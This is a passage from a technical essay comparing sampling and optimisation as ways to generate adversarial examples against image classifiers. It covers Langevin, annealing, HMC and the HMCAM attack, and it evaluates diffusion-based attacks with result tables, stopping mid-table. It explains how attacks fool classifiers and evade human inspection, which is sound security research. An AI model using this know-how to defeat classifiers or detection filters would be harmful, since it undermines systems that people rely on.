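In the linear example, optimisation and sampling both take almost no computation. More generally, when the energy is convex (bowl-shaped), an efficient method for either task gives an efficient method for the other. Without convexity, an efficient method for one task, whether optimisation or sampling, does not guarantee an efficient method for the other.

Talwar (2019), in *Computational Separations between Sampling and Optimization*, gives a simple case where sampling is easier. The inputs fill a ball of radius 1, and the energy never changes by more than the distance moved. If its value at the centre is E(0), it can't fall below E(0) − 1 anywhere. The sampler draws a point uniformly from the ball and accepts it with probability

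exp(−(E(x) − E(0) + 1)/τ),

and otherwise tries again. Accepted points are exact samples from the Gibbs distribution. At τ = 1, this takes at most e², or about 7.4, tries on average, however many dimensions there are.

Finding the minimum of such a function can be infeasible. Talwar's example is zero everywhere except for one small dip at a random place. In 100 dimensions, with a dip of radius 0.2, an algorithm that makes fewer than about 6 × 10^39 queries will almost certainly miss it. A sampler avoids this difficulty because it doesn't need to find the dip. At τ = 1, points in the dip are at most 1.22 times as likely as points elsewhere, and the dip fills less than 10^−69 of the ball, so an exact sampler will almost never return a point from it.

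For an attacker, the dip is the adversarial example. A theorem that sampling is faster than optimisation is little help if the sampler is fast because it can miss the inputs the attacker wants. Lowering the temperature gives the dip more of the probability, but it also raises the upper bound on the average number of tries, e^(2/τ), which is 485 million at τ = 0.1.

The result that prompted Talwar's work has the same limitation. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization*, studied energies that are uneven within a radius R and curve upwards everywhere outside it. They assume that the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance. With the smallest curvature outside the radius held fixed, Langevin sampling reaches a given accuracy in a number of steps that grows almost linearly with n, the number of dimensions. For some of these energies, any optimiser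 that works by querying the function and its derivatives needs at least about

(M·R²/ε)^(n/2)

queries to get within ε of the minimum. The proof again hides the minimum in one of exponentially many small balls.

The sampling bound also contains the factor exp(32·M·R²), which is about 8 × 10^13 even if M·R² is only 1. *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions* (2025) extends the comparison to a wider class of functions and notes that optimisation can be harder when M·R² grows more slowly than n. Images don't obviously meet this condition. The corners of the box of possible images are √n/2 from its centre, so if the uneven region fills the box, R² is n/4 and M·R² grows in proportion to n.

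Attackers also seldom need the global minimum. Ma and his co-authors point out that an optimiser can find a stationary point, where the gradient is almost zero, in only about 1/ε² gradient evaluations, where ε is the size of gradient the attacker will tolerate. PGD performs this kind of local search, and the attacker can use any point it reaches that fools the classifier. The exponential bound matters more to someone who has to show that no adversarial example exists.

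### When optimisation is the easier task

Talwar also proves the opposite separation. He builds energy functions whose lowest points correspond to the longest closed routes in a network. One of these routes is separate from the rest of the network and easy to find, so optimisation is easy. The rest of the network contains either no other route of that length or exponentially many.

At a low enough temperature, an accurate sampler would reveal whether there are other routes. It would return the easy route almost every time if there were no others, and almost never if there were exponentially many. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, so an efficient way to do it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. Talwar also constructs an energy for which gradient descent from a random start almost always reaches a lowest point, but sampling is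 still NP-hard.

On an undefended classifier, PGD quickly finds one adversarial example. A correct sampler has to draw from every group of adversarial examples in proportion to the group's probability, including groups that the optimiser never reaches. This takes extra computation, and the attacker may not need the information it provides about the whole distribution.

Sampling can become abruptly harder as the temperature falls. For another family of energies, Talwar shows that sampling is NP-hard below a critical temperature, while an efficient sampler exists above it, up to a very high temperature beyond which the proof doesn't apply. Sampling that is efficient at one temperature may therefore not be efficient at a slightly lower one.

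### Langevin sampling as an optimiser

A cold sampler is also an optimiser, because its draws lie close to the lowest energy. The question is how cold it has to be. Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, put the temperature into the update explicitly:

x_(k+1) = x_k − η·∇L(x_k) + √(2η·τ)·z_k.

They study a version that uses noisy gradient estimates, with exact gradients as a special case. The value at a draw from the resulting Gibbs distribution exceeds the minimum by about n·τ on average, up to a logarithmic factor. In the linear example, the average excess is exactly n·τ/2. An excess of this size supports Zhang and Wischik's description of samples from p_adv as close to the optimum of L only when τ is small compared with 1/n.

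Talwar gives a formula with explicit constants for energies with a bounded slope. For 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 and a slope of at most 1, a draw is within 0.1 of the minimum with 99% probability if the temperature is below about 1/227,000. A higher temperature may also be enough, but Ma and colleagues show that some energies do require the temperature τ to fall roughly as ε/n, again ignoring logarithmic factors. At that temperature, their bound on the number of Langevin steps is exponential in n, so the advantage over optimisers disappears.

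The number of steps also depends on the spectral gap, which measures how quickly a chain forgets its starting point. The gap is small when high-energy ridges separate the low-energy regions. *Global Convergence of Langevin Dynamics Based Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization* (2017) improves the earlier rates. With exact gradients and a single loss function, its bound on the number of gradient evaluations is proportional to n divided by the product of the gap and the allowed error, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound grows as the temperature falls, because the gap shrinks.

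### Annealing

Simulated annealing is designed to avoid this problem by starting at a high temperature and cooling gradually. While hot, the chain crosses ridges easily and explores many regions. As the temperature falls, it spends more of its time in the deeper regions, and near zero it behaves like gradient descent, so a run starts as sampling and ends as optimisation.

Cooling has to be slow because a Metropolis–Hastings chain crosses ridges less often as the temperature τ falls. It accepts a step up a ridge of height 5 with probability exp(−5/τ), which is one attempt in 148 at τ = 1, one in 22,000 at τ = 0.5 and one in 485 million at τ = 0.25. Each halving of the temperature squares the waiting time. If the schedule cools faster than the chain can cross the ridge, the chain stays in whichever region it already occupied.

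That can be the wrong region if it is wider than the one with the lowest point. In the example with A and B, the chain spends nearly all its time in the wider region B until the temperature falls to about 0.065. A becomes more likely than B only below that temperature, but if a ridge of height 5 separates them, a crossing then takes about 10^33 attempts. The annealed chain therefore almost certainly ends at the bottom of B, even though A is lower.

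Annealed Langevin methods lower both the step size and the temperature over time. Raginsky and colleagues trace the theory of these methods to work by Gelfand and Mitter in 1991. If the step size and temperature stay fixed, the chain never settles at a minimum and can at best approach a stationary distribution. An attacker who anneals is running a randomised optimiser rather than sampling from that distribution, and how often each final image appears depends on the cooling schedule.

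### Which assumptions a neural classifier meets

Talwar's fast sampler needs only a limit on the slope, which ordinary convolutional networks with ReLU units have, but that limit is likely to be large. If the energy can fall by 10 within the allowed distance, the guarantee on the average number of tries is no better than e^20, or about 485 million. A classifier that small changes can fool has steep slopes in some directions, which weakens this guarantee.

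The Langevin results of Ma et al. and Raginsky et al. require a gradient that changes gradually. Like Lamperski's theorem, they therefore don't cover ReLU networks or the Carlini–Wagner margin.

Raginsky and colleagues also require a pull back towards the centre that grows in proportion to distance. Squared L2 distance meets this condition if the gradient of the attack loss is bounded. Plain L2 distance, which Zhang and Wischik list for their MNIST figure, does not, because its pull is equally strong at every distance. Limits on pixel values would keep the chain bounded, but the theorem covers chains without such limits. Lamperski's result covers projected chains, which are kept within limits, but its constants are too large to be useful for images.

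Ma and his co-authors make the stronger assumption that the energy curves upwards everywhere beyond some radius. Squared distance curves upwards by a fixed amount, but a network's loss may curve downwards by more, even far from the original image, and ordinary training doesn't rule this out.

The hardness results apply to functions built to be difficult, and a trained classifier may not resemble them. PGD's success on undefended networks shows that finding one adversarial example is usually easy, but there is no comparable evidence that sampling all of them in the right proportions at a low temperature is easy.

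## Do practical chains reach the distribution they aim at?

A Langevin chain approaches its Gibbs distribution if its steps are small and it runs long enough. Attackers usually want faster results, so they keep only the sign of the gradient, clamp the pixels, reuse momentum and stop after perhaps a hundred steps. These changes can make an attack stronger, but the chain may then sample from a different distribution or not sample at all.

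### What a correct chain needs

A chain has to keep its target distribution stationary, but this isn't enough. Power and Vasdekis (2025) point out in *Some aspects of robustness in modern Markov Chain Monte Carlo* that a chain which never moves keeps every distribution stationary. The chain must also converge to the target from almost any starting point, a property called ergodicity.

Most samplers achieve stationarity through reversibility, the balance between moves in both directions that the three-point chain had. Plain Langevin steps are only approximately reversible, which is why the one-pixel chain with η = 0.001 had a variance 5% too large. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) removes this bias by treating each step as a proposal and accepting or rejecting it with the Metropolis–Hastings rule, but rejected moves slow the chain down.

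Sign gradients distort the sampled distribution more than a large step size does. In the one-pixel example, the target is a Gaussian with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1. If the attacker replaces the gradient with its sign and adds the usual Langevin noise, the chain's density approaches exp(−|x − 0.6|) as the steps shrink, however sharply L curves. Between 0 and 1, this density never falls below about 55% of its peak, so the chain moves over the whole range of pixel values. A Metropolis–Hastings correction would fix this, since it works with almost any proposal whose probabilities the attacker can compute.

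Clamping makes that computation harder. If a pixel is at 0.02 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.045, about a third of the proposals fall below zero, ignoring the gradient, and clamping sets them all to exactly 0. The probability of proposing exactly 0.02 from 0 is zero, so the usual ratio of forward and reverse probabilities no longer works. Reflection, which would move a pixel proposed at −0.01 to 0.01, avoids the problem for symmetric proposals.

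Even a chain with exact acceptance probabilities can get trapped behind a high ridge, as the annealed chain did in region B. An attack chain could therefore spend its whole run in one group of adversarial examples.

Starting at a higher temperature helps only if the hot distribution has enough in common with the target. Gabrié (2026), in *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling*, gives the example of protein simulations. A high temperature can unfold the molecule completely, so the hot samples carry little information about its folded shape. An image chain hot enough to turn a digit into static would have the same problem.

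### How far the Langevin guarantee reaches

Lamperski's theorem covers clamped chains, but not ones that use sign steps. It compares the chain with an idealised process that reflects at the boundary. The allowed set must be convex and bounded, with some interior. The gradient of L may change by at most ℓ per unit of distance, and the noise must be Gaussian with a variance tied to the step size.

The guaranteed speed of convergence depends on the product D²·ℓ·β, where D is the diameter of the allowed set and β is the inverse temperature, which is 1 for p_adv. Lamperski proves fast convergence when this product is below 8. Above that, the guaranteed rate can become exponentially slow.

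On MNIST, D² is 784. Squared L2 distance with weight c1 has ℓ = 2·c1, so the distance term alone meets the condition only if c1 is below about 0.005. At that value, the matching Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 10 per pixel, while pixel values run from 0 to 1. The guarantee therefore gives fast convergence only when the distance term hardly restricts the image.

A chain has better prospects of reaching its target distribution when the allowed set is small. If each value in a CIFAR-10 image may change by at most 2/255, D² is only 0.76, and ℓ can be as large as 10.6. Whether a classifier meets this limit depends on how abruptly its gradients change and on the weight c2.

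A chain can also work well where the guarantee is weak. In the one-pixel example, D²·ℓ·β is 100. At η = 0.001, Lamperski's formula then guarantees only that the error from the starting point shrinks by a factor of 2.7 every 29 billion steps, while the actual chain needs about ten steps for the same reduction.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Langevin chains explore slowly because each step adds fresh noise, and successive steps partly cancel. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gives the point a momentum v, which lets it travel a long way in a consistent direction. One transition has three parts:

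1. Draw v from a Gaussian with variance 1 in every coordinate.
2. Simulate the motion with "leapfrog" steps. Each step changes v by −(η/2)·∇E(x), moves x by η·v, then changes v by −(η/2)·∇E(x) at the new position.
3. Accept the end point with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)), where H = E(x) + |v|²/2. Otherwise stay at the old point.

Suppose E(x) = x²/2, the energy of a standard Gaussian, and the chain is at x = 1 with η = 0.5. It draws v = 1. The first half-step lowers v to 0.75, the point moves to 1.375, and the second half-step lowers v to 0.406. The energy of the position has risen from 0.5 to 0.945, but the kinetic energy has fallen by almost as much, so H has risen only from 1 to 1.028. The chain accepts the move with probability 0.97. It would accept the same move from a symmetric random proposal with probability 0.64.

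Starting from 1.375 with the momentum reversed, the same leapfrog step returns exactly to x = 1. Leapfrog steps also preserve volume, so a small cloud of starting positions and momenta may change shape but not size. In *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, Neal (2012) uses these two properties to prove that the acceptance rule leaves the target distribution stationary. If the motion expanded or shrank the cloud, the rule would need an extra factor for the change in volume, as *Practical Bayesian System Identification using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2020) explains.

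Drawing a new random momentum is just as important, because exact motion keeps H constant. If the chain kept its old momentum, the energy of the position could never exceed the initial H. A new momentum moves the chain to a different value of H.

HMC still has limits on images. The error in H can grow with the number of dimensions, which lowers the acceptance rate unless the steps get smaller, according to *Improving sampling efficacy on high dimensional distributions with thin high density regions* (2022). HMC is also a local method and rarely crosses high barriers.

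### HMCAM: momentum without a random draw

HMCAM, short for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Accumulated Momentum, is a 2020 attack that aims to produce a sequence of adversarial examples for each image. At step t, with g_t as the gradient of the classifier's loss, it updates two running averages for every pixel value:

v_t = β1·v_(t−1) + (1 − β1)·g_t

e_t = β2·e_(t−1) + (1 − β2)·g_t².

The attack moves the image in the direction of v, taking smaller steps in coordinates where e has been large. It uses the largest e so far, so the steps don't grow again, and keeps the total change within ε. After T steps it accepts or rejects the end point, resets both averages to zero and starts another round. This is close to Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks, with an acceptance test between rounds.

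The HMCAM paper presents FGSM and PGD as members of the same family. In Hamiltonian motion, the position moves along the slope of the kinetic energy. If the kinetic energy is |v| instead of |v|²/2, that slope is the sign of v. Starting with zero momentum, adding one gradient and moving then gives an FGSM step. Several such steps, each with fresh momentum, give iterative FGSM, and carrying the momentum over gives momentum PGD. The resemblance is only in the update rule. The paper's own comparison shows that none of these attacks has a Metropolis–Hastings correction, and that PGD samples only its independent random starts.

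A sampler can correctly use |v| as the kinetic energy if it draws v from the matching Laplace distribution and varies the step size at random. With a fixed step size, each pixel value would stay on a grid.

HMCAM departs from HMC more seriously by setting the momentum to zero at the start of each round. From there, exact Hamiltonian motion could never raise the potential energy above its starting value, so each round of HMCAM descends towards lower energy. In the Gaussian example, a chain at x = 1 that always restarted with zero momentum would stay between −1 and 1, although 32% of the distribution lies outside that range.

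Resetting the momentum also removes most of the randomness. From a given point, the next path is always the same, and only the acceptance test is random. After two rounds, a run can return only its starting point, the end of the first path or the end of the second.

The steps aren't reversible either. Their sizes depend on gradients computed along the way, so reversing the momentum at the end and rerunning the procedure doesn't retrace the path. The running average also acts as friction, because each update multiplies the old momentum by β1. With β1 = 0.9, a common choice, one update on a CIFAR-10 image shrinks the volume of momentum space by a factor of about 10^141. The ordinary Metropolis–Hastings rule has no term for this shrinkage, so applying the rule at the end of each round does not make the target distribution stationary.

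The designers call the resulting sequence "an approximate Markov chain", arguing that each new gradient has little weight in the average. But this leaves more weight on earlier gradients, which makes the sequence of positions less like a Markov chain, since the next position depends on more than the current one. The reset does make the positions at the end of each round a Markov chain, but not one with the intended stationary distribution.

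A sampler can adapt to its history and still sample from its target distribution. *Choosing the right MCMC sampler* (Poppelaars and van Daalen, 2026) describes adaptive Metropolis, which uses all earlier samples to adjust its proposals. Like HMCAM, it isn't a Markov chain, but it has been proved to sample correctly under certain conditions. HMCAM would need a comparable proof to establish that it samples correctly too.

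### Where HMCAM's success comes from

The main CIFAR-10 experiments allowed changes of up to 2/255 and gave each iterative attack 100 steps. HMCAM divided them into two rounds of 50. A version called AI-FGSM used the same accumulated momentum and adaptive steps in a single round of 100, so comparing the two gives an estimate of what the repetition adds. The table shows success rates for examples made against a ResNet32 network.

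| Attack | ResNet32 itself | VGG16 | ResNeXt | DenseNet121 | Adversarially trained ResNet32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.1% | 34.9% | 49.4% | 56.5% | 4.6% |
| Momentum PGD | 98.9% | 37.9% | 55.5% | 61.0% | 7.4% |
| AI-FGSM (one round) | 98.8% | 42.2% | 58.1% | 64.1% | 9.6% |
| HMCAM (two rounds) | 98.8% | 42.7% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 10.0% |

Against VGG16, HMCAM gains 3.0 points from momentum, 4.3 from accumulated momentum with adaptive steps, and 0.5 from the second round. Averaged over all 16 transfer results, which include examples made against three other networks, these changes add 4.1, 2.1 and 1.0 points. The first two are changes to the optimiser, and they account for about 85% of HMCAM's advantage over PGD. The rates are reported without a spread, so differences of half a point are hard to interpret.

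It is unsurprising that momentum helps. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong and colleagues had already improved transfer by adding momentum to an iterative attack that used no sampling, and they won two attack competitions in 2017.

VGG16 is the exception. With full access to the network, AI-FGSM succeeded on 86.8% of images and HMCAM on 93.3%. The second round also improved the success of VGG16 examples on other networks by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 0.6 for examples made against the other three. PGD succeeded on only 80.6% of images against VGG16 and at least 95% against the others, so searches probably get stuck more often on VGG16. Resetting the averages lets the step sizes grow again, which could free a stuck search. Testing a version that resets the averages but accepts every end point would show whether the acceptance test contributes anything.

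The preprint's text greatly overstates HMCAM's advantage over momentum PGD in one comparison. For examples made against ResNeXt and tested on DenseNet121, the text gives 78.37% for HMCAM and 42.53% for momentum PGD. The results table gives 76.55% for momentum PGD, and 42.53% is HMCAM's own result on VGG16.

Tests on ImageNet also point to faster optimisation. Against an adversarially trained network with changes of up to 16/255, HMCAM succeeded on 17.3% of images after ten steps, compared with 5.5% for PGD. After 100 steps, the figures were 35.1% and 31.0%. Ten steps leave a chain little time to sample, whereas a faster optimiser would take a large early lead that shrinks as the slower one catches up.

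### Short runs and long runs

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2021), in *Stochastic Security*, give a sense of how long an image chain depends on its starting point. They used Langevin chains, sampling from an energy-based model of CIFAR-10 images, to clean images before classification. They hoped the chains would remove an attacker's changes while keeping the subject of the picture.

After ten steps, the classifier got only 0.01% of the attacked images right, so the adversarial changes had survived. After 1,500 steps, it got 78.9% of attacked images and 84.1% of unaltered images right, though an attack designed for this defence lowered the 78.9% to 54.9%. Runs of up to about 100 steps gave almost no protection. Small adversarial changes therefore survived for roughly as long as HMCAM's main experiments ran, although the two methods use different energies and step sizes.

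Even 1,500 steps were far too few to sample the whole distribution. If the model represents the ten classes equally, a chain that no longer depended on its starting image would produce each class equally often, and the classifier would be right only about 10% of the time. The defence works because the chain loses small details quickly but takes much longer to change the image's class, for example from a cat to a ship.

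More sampling steps don't always give better images, because the model may be wrong. Earlier work showed that energy-based models often produce realistic images from short chains and oversaturated ones from long chains. Training adjusts such a model until short chains look right, but the model may assign higher density to quite different images. Hill and colleagues, building on this work, fixed the problem by training first with Adam and then with plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate, which gradually made the long-chain images resemble the short-chain ones.

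If a distance distribution has this flaw, running the chain for longer brings the samples closer to the stated density but further from realistic images. The energy-based models that Zhang and Wischik trained on altered digits could be affected. Comparing images after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps would show whether they are.

### Checks that an attack paper could report

Power and Vasdekis ran MALA for 10,000 steps on a Gaussian with only two dimensions. They chose the step size so that the chain accepted 50% to 60% of its proposals, a recommended range for MALA, and plotted the path and the correlation between samples. Two rounds of HMCAM give at most two acceptance decisions per image, too few for any such check. For a longer chain, several are cheap:

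- **A known answer.** Run the same code on the earlier linear example, where draws at temperature 1 should average 1,536 above the minimum of L. If they average 10 above it, the chain is much too cold or has hardly moved.
- **Effective sample size.** This is the number of independent draws that would estimate an average equally well. In the one-pixel chain with η = 0.001, each value has a correlation of 0.9 with the next, so 1,000 steps are worth about 53 independent draws.
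- **Several starting points.** Start chains from the original image, from noise and from the results of PGD, then compare their energies, their distances from the original and how often they visit each wrong label. A trapped chain can look perfectly stable until another one settles somewhere else.
- **Results across runs.** Poppelaars and van Daalen divide a test landscape into cells and compare how often the sampler visits each cell with how often it should. They also repeat runs with different random seeds and compare the best with the worst.

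Another check uses gradients that the attack computes anyway. For any pixel x between 0 and 1, correct samples satisfy

average of x(1 − x)·∂L/∂x = τ · average of (1 − 2x).

This holds because x(1 − x) is zero at both limits, so the derivative of x(1 − x)·exp(−L/τ) integrates to zero. In the one-pixel example, both sides should be about −0.2. With sign gradients, the left side is −1.5 and the right side is −0.05. This mismatch shows the error, and finding it doesn't require the normalising constant. A chain trapped in one region may still pass this check, so it doesn't replace comparing chains from several starting points.

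### When approximate draws are good enough

Missing the intended distribution may not matter to an attacker whose aim is to fool a classifier. Running the classifier on an image shows whether the image fools it, however the attacker found the image. HMCAM's transfer rates still measure how often its images fool other classifiers, even though its chain doesn't have the intended stationary distribution. A biased chain may suit an attacker better than an exact one if it finds low-energy images sooner or stops before the images deteriorate.

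This reply is convincing for claims about the images themselves, but it fails for claims that depend on how often they appear. Suppose an exact sampler would return type A errors 90% of the time and type B errors 10% of the time, while a biased chain returns only type B. Every image from the chain is a valid adversarial example, but anyone using those images to judge which error is more common would pick the wrong one. The right proportions matter to an auditor who uses the draws to estimate how much of the allowed set fools a classifier, and to a defender who wants training examples from the whole distribution.

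The reply also fails when a paper credits its results to sampling. The HMCAM paper says that its samples follow the desired distribution more closely than those from PGD with random starts, and gives the acceptance test as the reason. Higher success rates can't establish this, because a better optimiser would also produce them.

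## Which attacks succeed, transfer and keep the image's meaning?

In several published comparisons, attacks that sample from a product of two distributions have beaten ordinary optimisers. But these attacks usually also had a learned distance distribution and a rule for choosing among many draws, and the optimisers had neither. In experiments that separate the effects of these two additions from the effect of sampling, the additions account for most of the gain.

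### Handwritten digits, tuned to equal legibility

Zhang and Wischik took 20 MNIST test images of each digit and attacked each image towards all nine wrong labels, so every method produced 1,800 examples. They tuned each method until roughly 90% of its images still showed the original digit. Five annotators then labelled the images and had ten seconds for each. The attacks targeted MadryNet, an adversarially trained network. The "certified defence" in the table is a network trained to be provably robust.

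| Method | People read the original digit | Fools the victim | Fools MadryNet without adversarial training | Fools an ordinary ResNet | Fools a certified defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.4% | 25.3% | 15.1% | 10.2% | 10.7% |
| stAdv, which bends the image | 90.1% | 29.4% | 16.3% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Sampling, Gaussian distance | 89.3% | 30.2% | 17.4% | 10.9% | 12.3% |
| Sampling, learned distance, selection | 92.6% | 100% | 61.4% | 24.3% | 39.2% |

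The first and third rows come closest to isolating the effect of sampling, which is at most 4.9 points against the victim. That would be about three standard errors if the 1,800 attacks were independent, but each original digit is used in nine attacks, so the evidence is weaker than that. The two methods also differ in how they keep the image close to the original.

The success rate in the last row is 100% because Zhang and Wischik discarded every draw that failed. If draws with the Gaussian distance succeeded independently 30.2% of the time, taking ten draws and keeping one that succeeded would raise that method's success rate to 97%. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the increase from 30% to 100% comes from the learned distance.

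A second test suggests that the learned distance matters a good deal. Zhang and Wischik made each method just strong enough that nearly all its images fooled the network. At that strength, PGD usually destroyed the digit, and Gaussian sampling turned most 1s into the target digit. An attacker selecting from those images would find few that both fooled the network and remained legible.

An attack image must both fool the victim and stay legible, and separate percentages for the two properties give only a range for how many images do both. For PGD the range is 13.7% to 25.3%, because the separate rates are 88.4% and 25.3%, which add up to 113.7%. With the learned distance, every image fooled the victim, so the share that did both is exactly the share that stayed legible, 92.6%.

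The advantage in transfer mostly disappears once we allow for the different success rates. For PGD, the number of images that fooled the ordinarily trained MadryNet was 60% of the number that fooled the victim. The ratio was 58% for Gaussian sampling and 61% for the learned distance. On the ResNet, the ratios were 40%, 36% and 24% respectively. This calculation somewhat favours PGD, whose successes probably came from the easiest digits, but the learned distance still seems to transfer more often because it fools the victim more often.

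### Photographs and the people who inspect them

For ImageNet, Zhang and Wischik took 1,000 photographs without people in them and used gradients from a ResNet-50 to make one untargeted adversarial example from each. They compared their method with four attacks that mainly change colours. Annotators saw the original beside the altered picture and had to say which one a computer had modified. Annotators who could not tell the two apart would choose wrongly half the time.

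| Attack | People choose the wrong picture | Fools ResNet-50 | Average over eight other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 2.6% | 94.2% | 66.2% |
| cAdv | 16.9% | 93.3% | 55.2% |
| ACE | 11.2% | 91.2% | 49.9% |
| ColorFool | 6.7% | 90.4% | 50.3% |
| Sampling, c = 5 | 31.2% | 84.5% | 51.6% |
| Sampling, c = 10 | 28.3% | 88.4% | 55.9% |
| Sampling, c = 20 | 25.4% | 91.3% | 59.6% |

Three of the eight other networks have adversarial training. Raising the classifier weight c from 5 to 20 increases transfer by 8.0 points and reduces concealment by 5.8 points. At c = 10, the sampler does slightly better than cAdv on transfer and much better on concealment. NCF, which recolours separate regions of the picture, transfers best, but people spotted its images 97.4% of the time. It would be the better choice against an automatic filter with no human review.

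An image can look edited and still keep its meaning. A dog with purple fur, for example, has obviously been edited but is still a dog, so NCF's 2.6% doesn't show that its images lost their meaning.

None of the other attacks in the comparison used a diffusion model. The experiment is good evidence that changes made with a generative model are less noticeable than recolouring, but it can't show whether sampling from that model works better than optimising with it.

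### One optimiser run against ten draws

A later experiment by Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues includes a competing method that also uses a diffusion model. They attacked ResNet-50 with 26 objects and 30 target classes, giving 780 examples per method. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's top prediction was the chosen target.

DiffAttack, the competing method, uses optimisation. It runs a deterministic denoising process backwards to turn a photograph into a noisy version of its latent, the compressed form in which Stable Diffusion represents images. It then adjusts this noisy latent by gradient steps until the classifier mislabels the denoised picture. Another term in the loss keeps the result close to the original.

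In targeted tests, DiffAttack succeeded in 84.2% of cases and NCF in 1.2%. NCF's untargeted success rate was 94.2%, so targeted and untargeted rates aren't comparable. The samplers' success depended on the number of draws.

| Distance distribution | 1 draw | 5 draws | 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 26.0% | 50.4% | 59.2% |
| One object in many settings | 81.4% | 96.3% | 97.8% |

Widening the distance distribution from one image to a whole object adds 55.4 points with a single draw. Choosing among ten draws adds 33.2 points for one image and 16.4 for the object. Both effects are large, but widening the distribution adds more.

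When each method has to preserve one photograph, optimisation succeeds more often than sampling. A single run of DiffAttack beats the best of ten draws by 25 points. On the four other victim models that Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues tested, DiffAttack succeeded 81.4% to 91.9% of the time, compared with 51.2% to 63.9% for single-image sampling with ten draws.

This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, because the two attacks use different diffusion models. The sampler also takes the plain guided steps, which give the classifier less weight than the stated product requires. A sampler that weighted and copied its chains might narrow the gap.

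Concept-based sampling beat DiffAttack on all five victim models, but its lead varied from 13.6 points on ResNet-50 to 4.1 on ViT-Base, a transformer. When limited to one sample on ResNet-50, it was 2.8 points behind. Unlike DiffAttack, it could also change the pose and background, and the experiment included no optimiser with the same freedom.

One of the five classifiers attacked was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Single-image sampling succeeded against it in 61.3% of cases, compared with 59.2% against the ordinary ResNet-50. If robust classifiers leave less overlap between the two distributions, the rate should be lower on the robust model, but the problem seen clearly on MNIST did not reduce it here.

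### Why ten draws don't give 95%

If every draw had the same independent 26.0% chance of success, the chance that at least one of M draws succeeds would be

1 − (1 − 0.260)^M,

which is 78% for five draws and 95% for ten. The observed rates were 50.4% and 59.2%. Failures therefore cluster: some combinations of object and target succeed on almost every draw, and others almost never.

These figures fit well with a simple model in which each combination has its own success probability and these probabilities follow a beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1. With parameters 0.31 and 0.89, the average probability is 0.26, and the model predicts 50% success after five draws and 59% after ten.

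Under that model, 100 draws would reach only about 80%, and reaching 95% would take nearly 9,000. These figures extrapolate far beyond the data, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But the model explains why taking more draws is a poor remedy for a narrow distance distribution, since most of the extra draws go to combinations where success is very unlikely.

The same clustering affects optimisers, so DiffAttack's failures probably aren't independent. If they were, two runs per combination would raise its success rate from 84.2% to 97.5%, almost the same as the rate for ten concept-based draws. Only a test with restarts would show how much a second run helps.

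### Does the picture still show the same thing?

Five annotators compared each adversarial picture with an original and voted on whether both showed the "same item". The last column below gives the smallest share of pictures that could have met both conditions.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Hits the target | Judged the same item | Both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACA | 6.0% | 28.1% | 0% |
| DiffAttack | 84.2% | 75.8% | 60.0% |
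| Single-image sampling, best of ten | 59.2% | 80.4% | 39.6% |
| Concept-based, conservative choice | 97.8% | 96.5% | 94.4% |
| Concept-based, aggressive choice | 97.8% | 88.1% | 85.9% |

ACA also optimises a diffusion latent, but has more freedom to change the image's content. When DiffAttack failed to keep an image's meaning, it was often because it got details wrong. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues describe a chow chow that lost its forelegs and a trainer that lost a coloured stripe.

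Human scores for preserving the item were 4.6 points higher for single-image sampling than for DiffAttack, but sampling made the classifier predict the target class much less often. An attack that barely changes the picture will usually pass the human test and fail to fool the classifier, so the higher score is weak evidence that sampling itself preserves the item better.

The instructions to the annotators also mattered. Annotators were told to answer "no" if a clear difference in colour affected recognition, but they were not told to object to a new background. This favours attacks that change the setting over attacks that change colours, such as NCF, which scored 18.6%.

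The methods rank differently on an automatic measure that compares images using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. By this measure, NCF's pictures were the most similar to the originals, at 0.873, followed by single-image sampling at 0.858. The conservative concept-based attack scored 0.828. The paper nevertheless says that both concept-based versions beat the other methods on its similarity and quality measures. CLIP similarity presumably depends on the background as well as the object, so choosing between the two rankings requires deciding what the attack has to preserve.

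### Transfer depends on the choice among draws

Targeted transfer was rare for every method. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues counted a transfer as successful if the target appeared among another network's top five labels, which would happen 0.5% of the time by chance. On average across eight networks, DiffAttack succeeded 4.1% of the time and single-image sampling 2.5%.

The concept-based attack had either the lowest or the highest transfer rate of the three attacks, depending on how it broke ties. Its images transferred 1.8% of the time under the conservative rule, which prefers low target probabilities, and 6.1% under the aggressive rule, which prefers high ones. Both rules selected from the same distribution, so the change of rule alone more than tripled the transfer rate, but it also lowered the "same item" vote by 8.5 points.

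The distance distribution affects transfer even without selection among draws. Under a looser criterion, which only requires the target to be among DenseNet's top 100 labels, one draw succeeded 26.7% of the time for a single image and 53.1% for a whole object. Choosing conservatively among ten draws lowered the whole-object rate to 41.0%, because it tends to select pictures that only just fool the first network.

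*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) generates a new picture from noise instead of starting from an original photograph. The attacker chooses a true class and a target class. At each step, the sampler steers the picture partly towards a prompt naming both classes, and uses the gradient of a surrogate classifier, one the attacker can access, to push it towards the target class. During part of the run, the sampler also adds noise back and removes it again to repair damage from the steering. If the finished picture fails, the attacker tries again with stronger guidance.

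These retries make NatADiff a search that uses a sampler. The guidance strength varies between pictures, so no single stated density describes the results. The next table gives untargeted error rates, averaged over eight networks, for examples made with a ResNet-50.

| Attack | Starts from | Average error on eight other networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Photograph | 5.7% |
| PGD | Photograph | 7.3% |
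| AutoAttack | Photograph | 8.2% |
| NCF | Photograph | 30.0% |
| DiffAttack | Photograph | 41.6% |
| ACA | Photograph | 49.6% |
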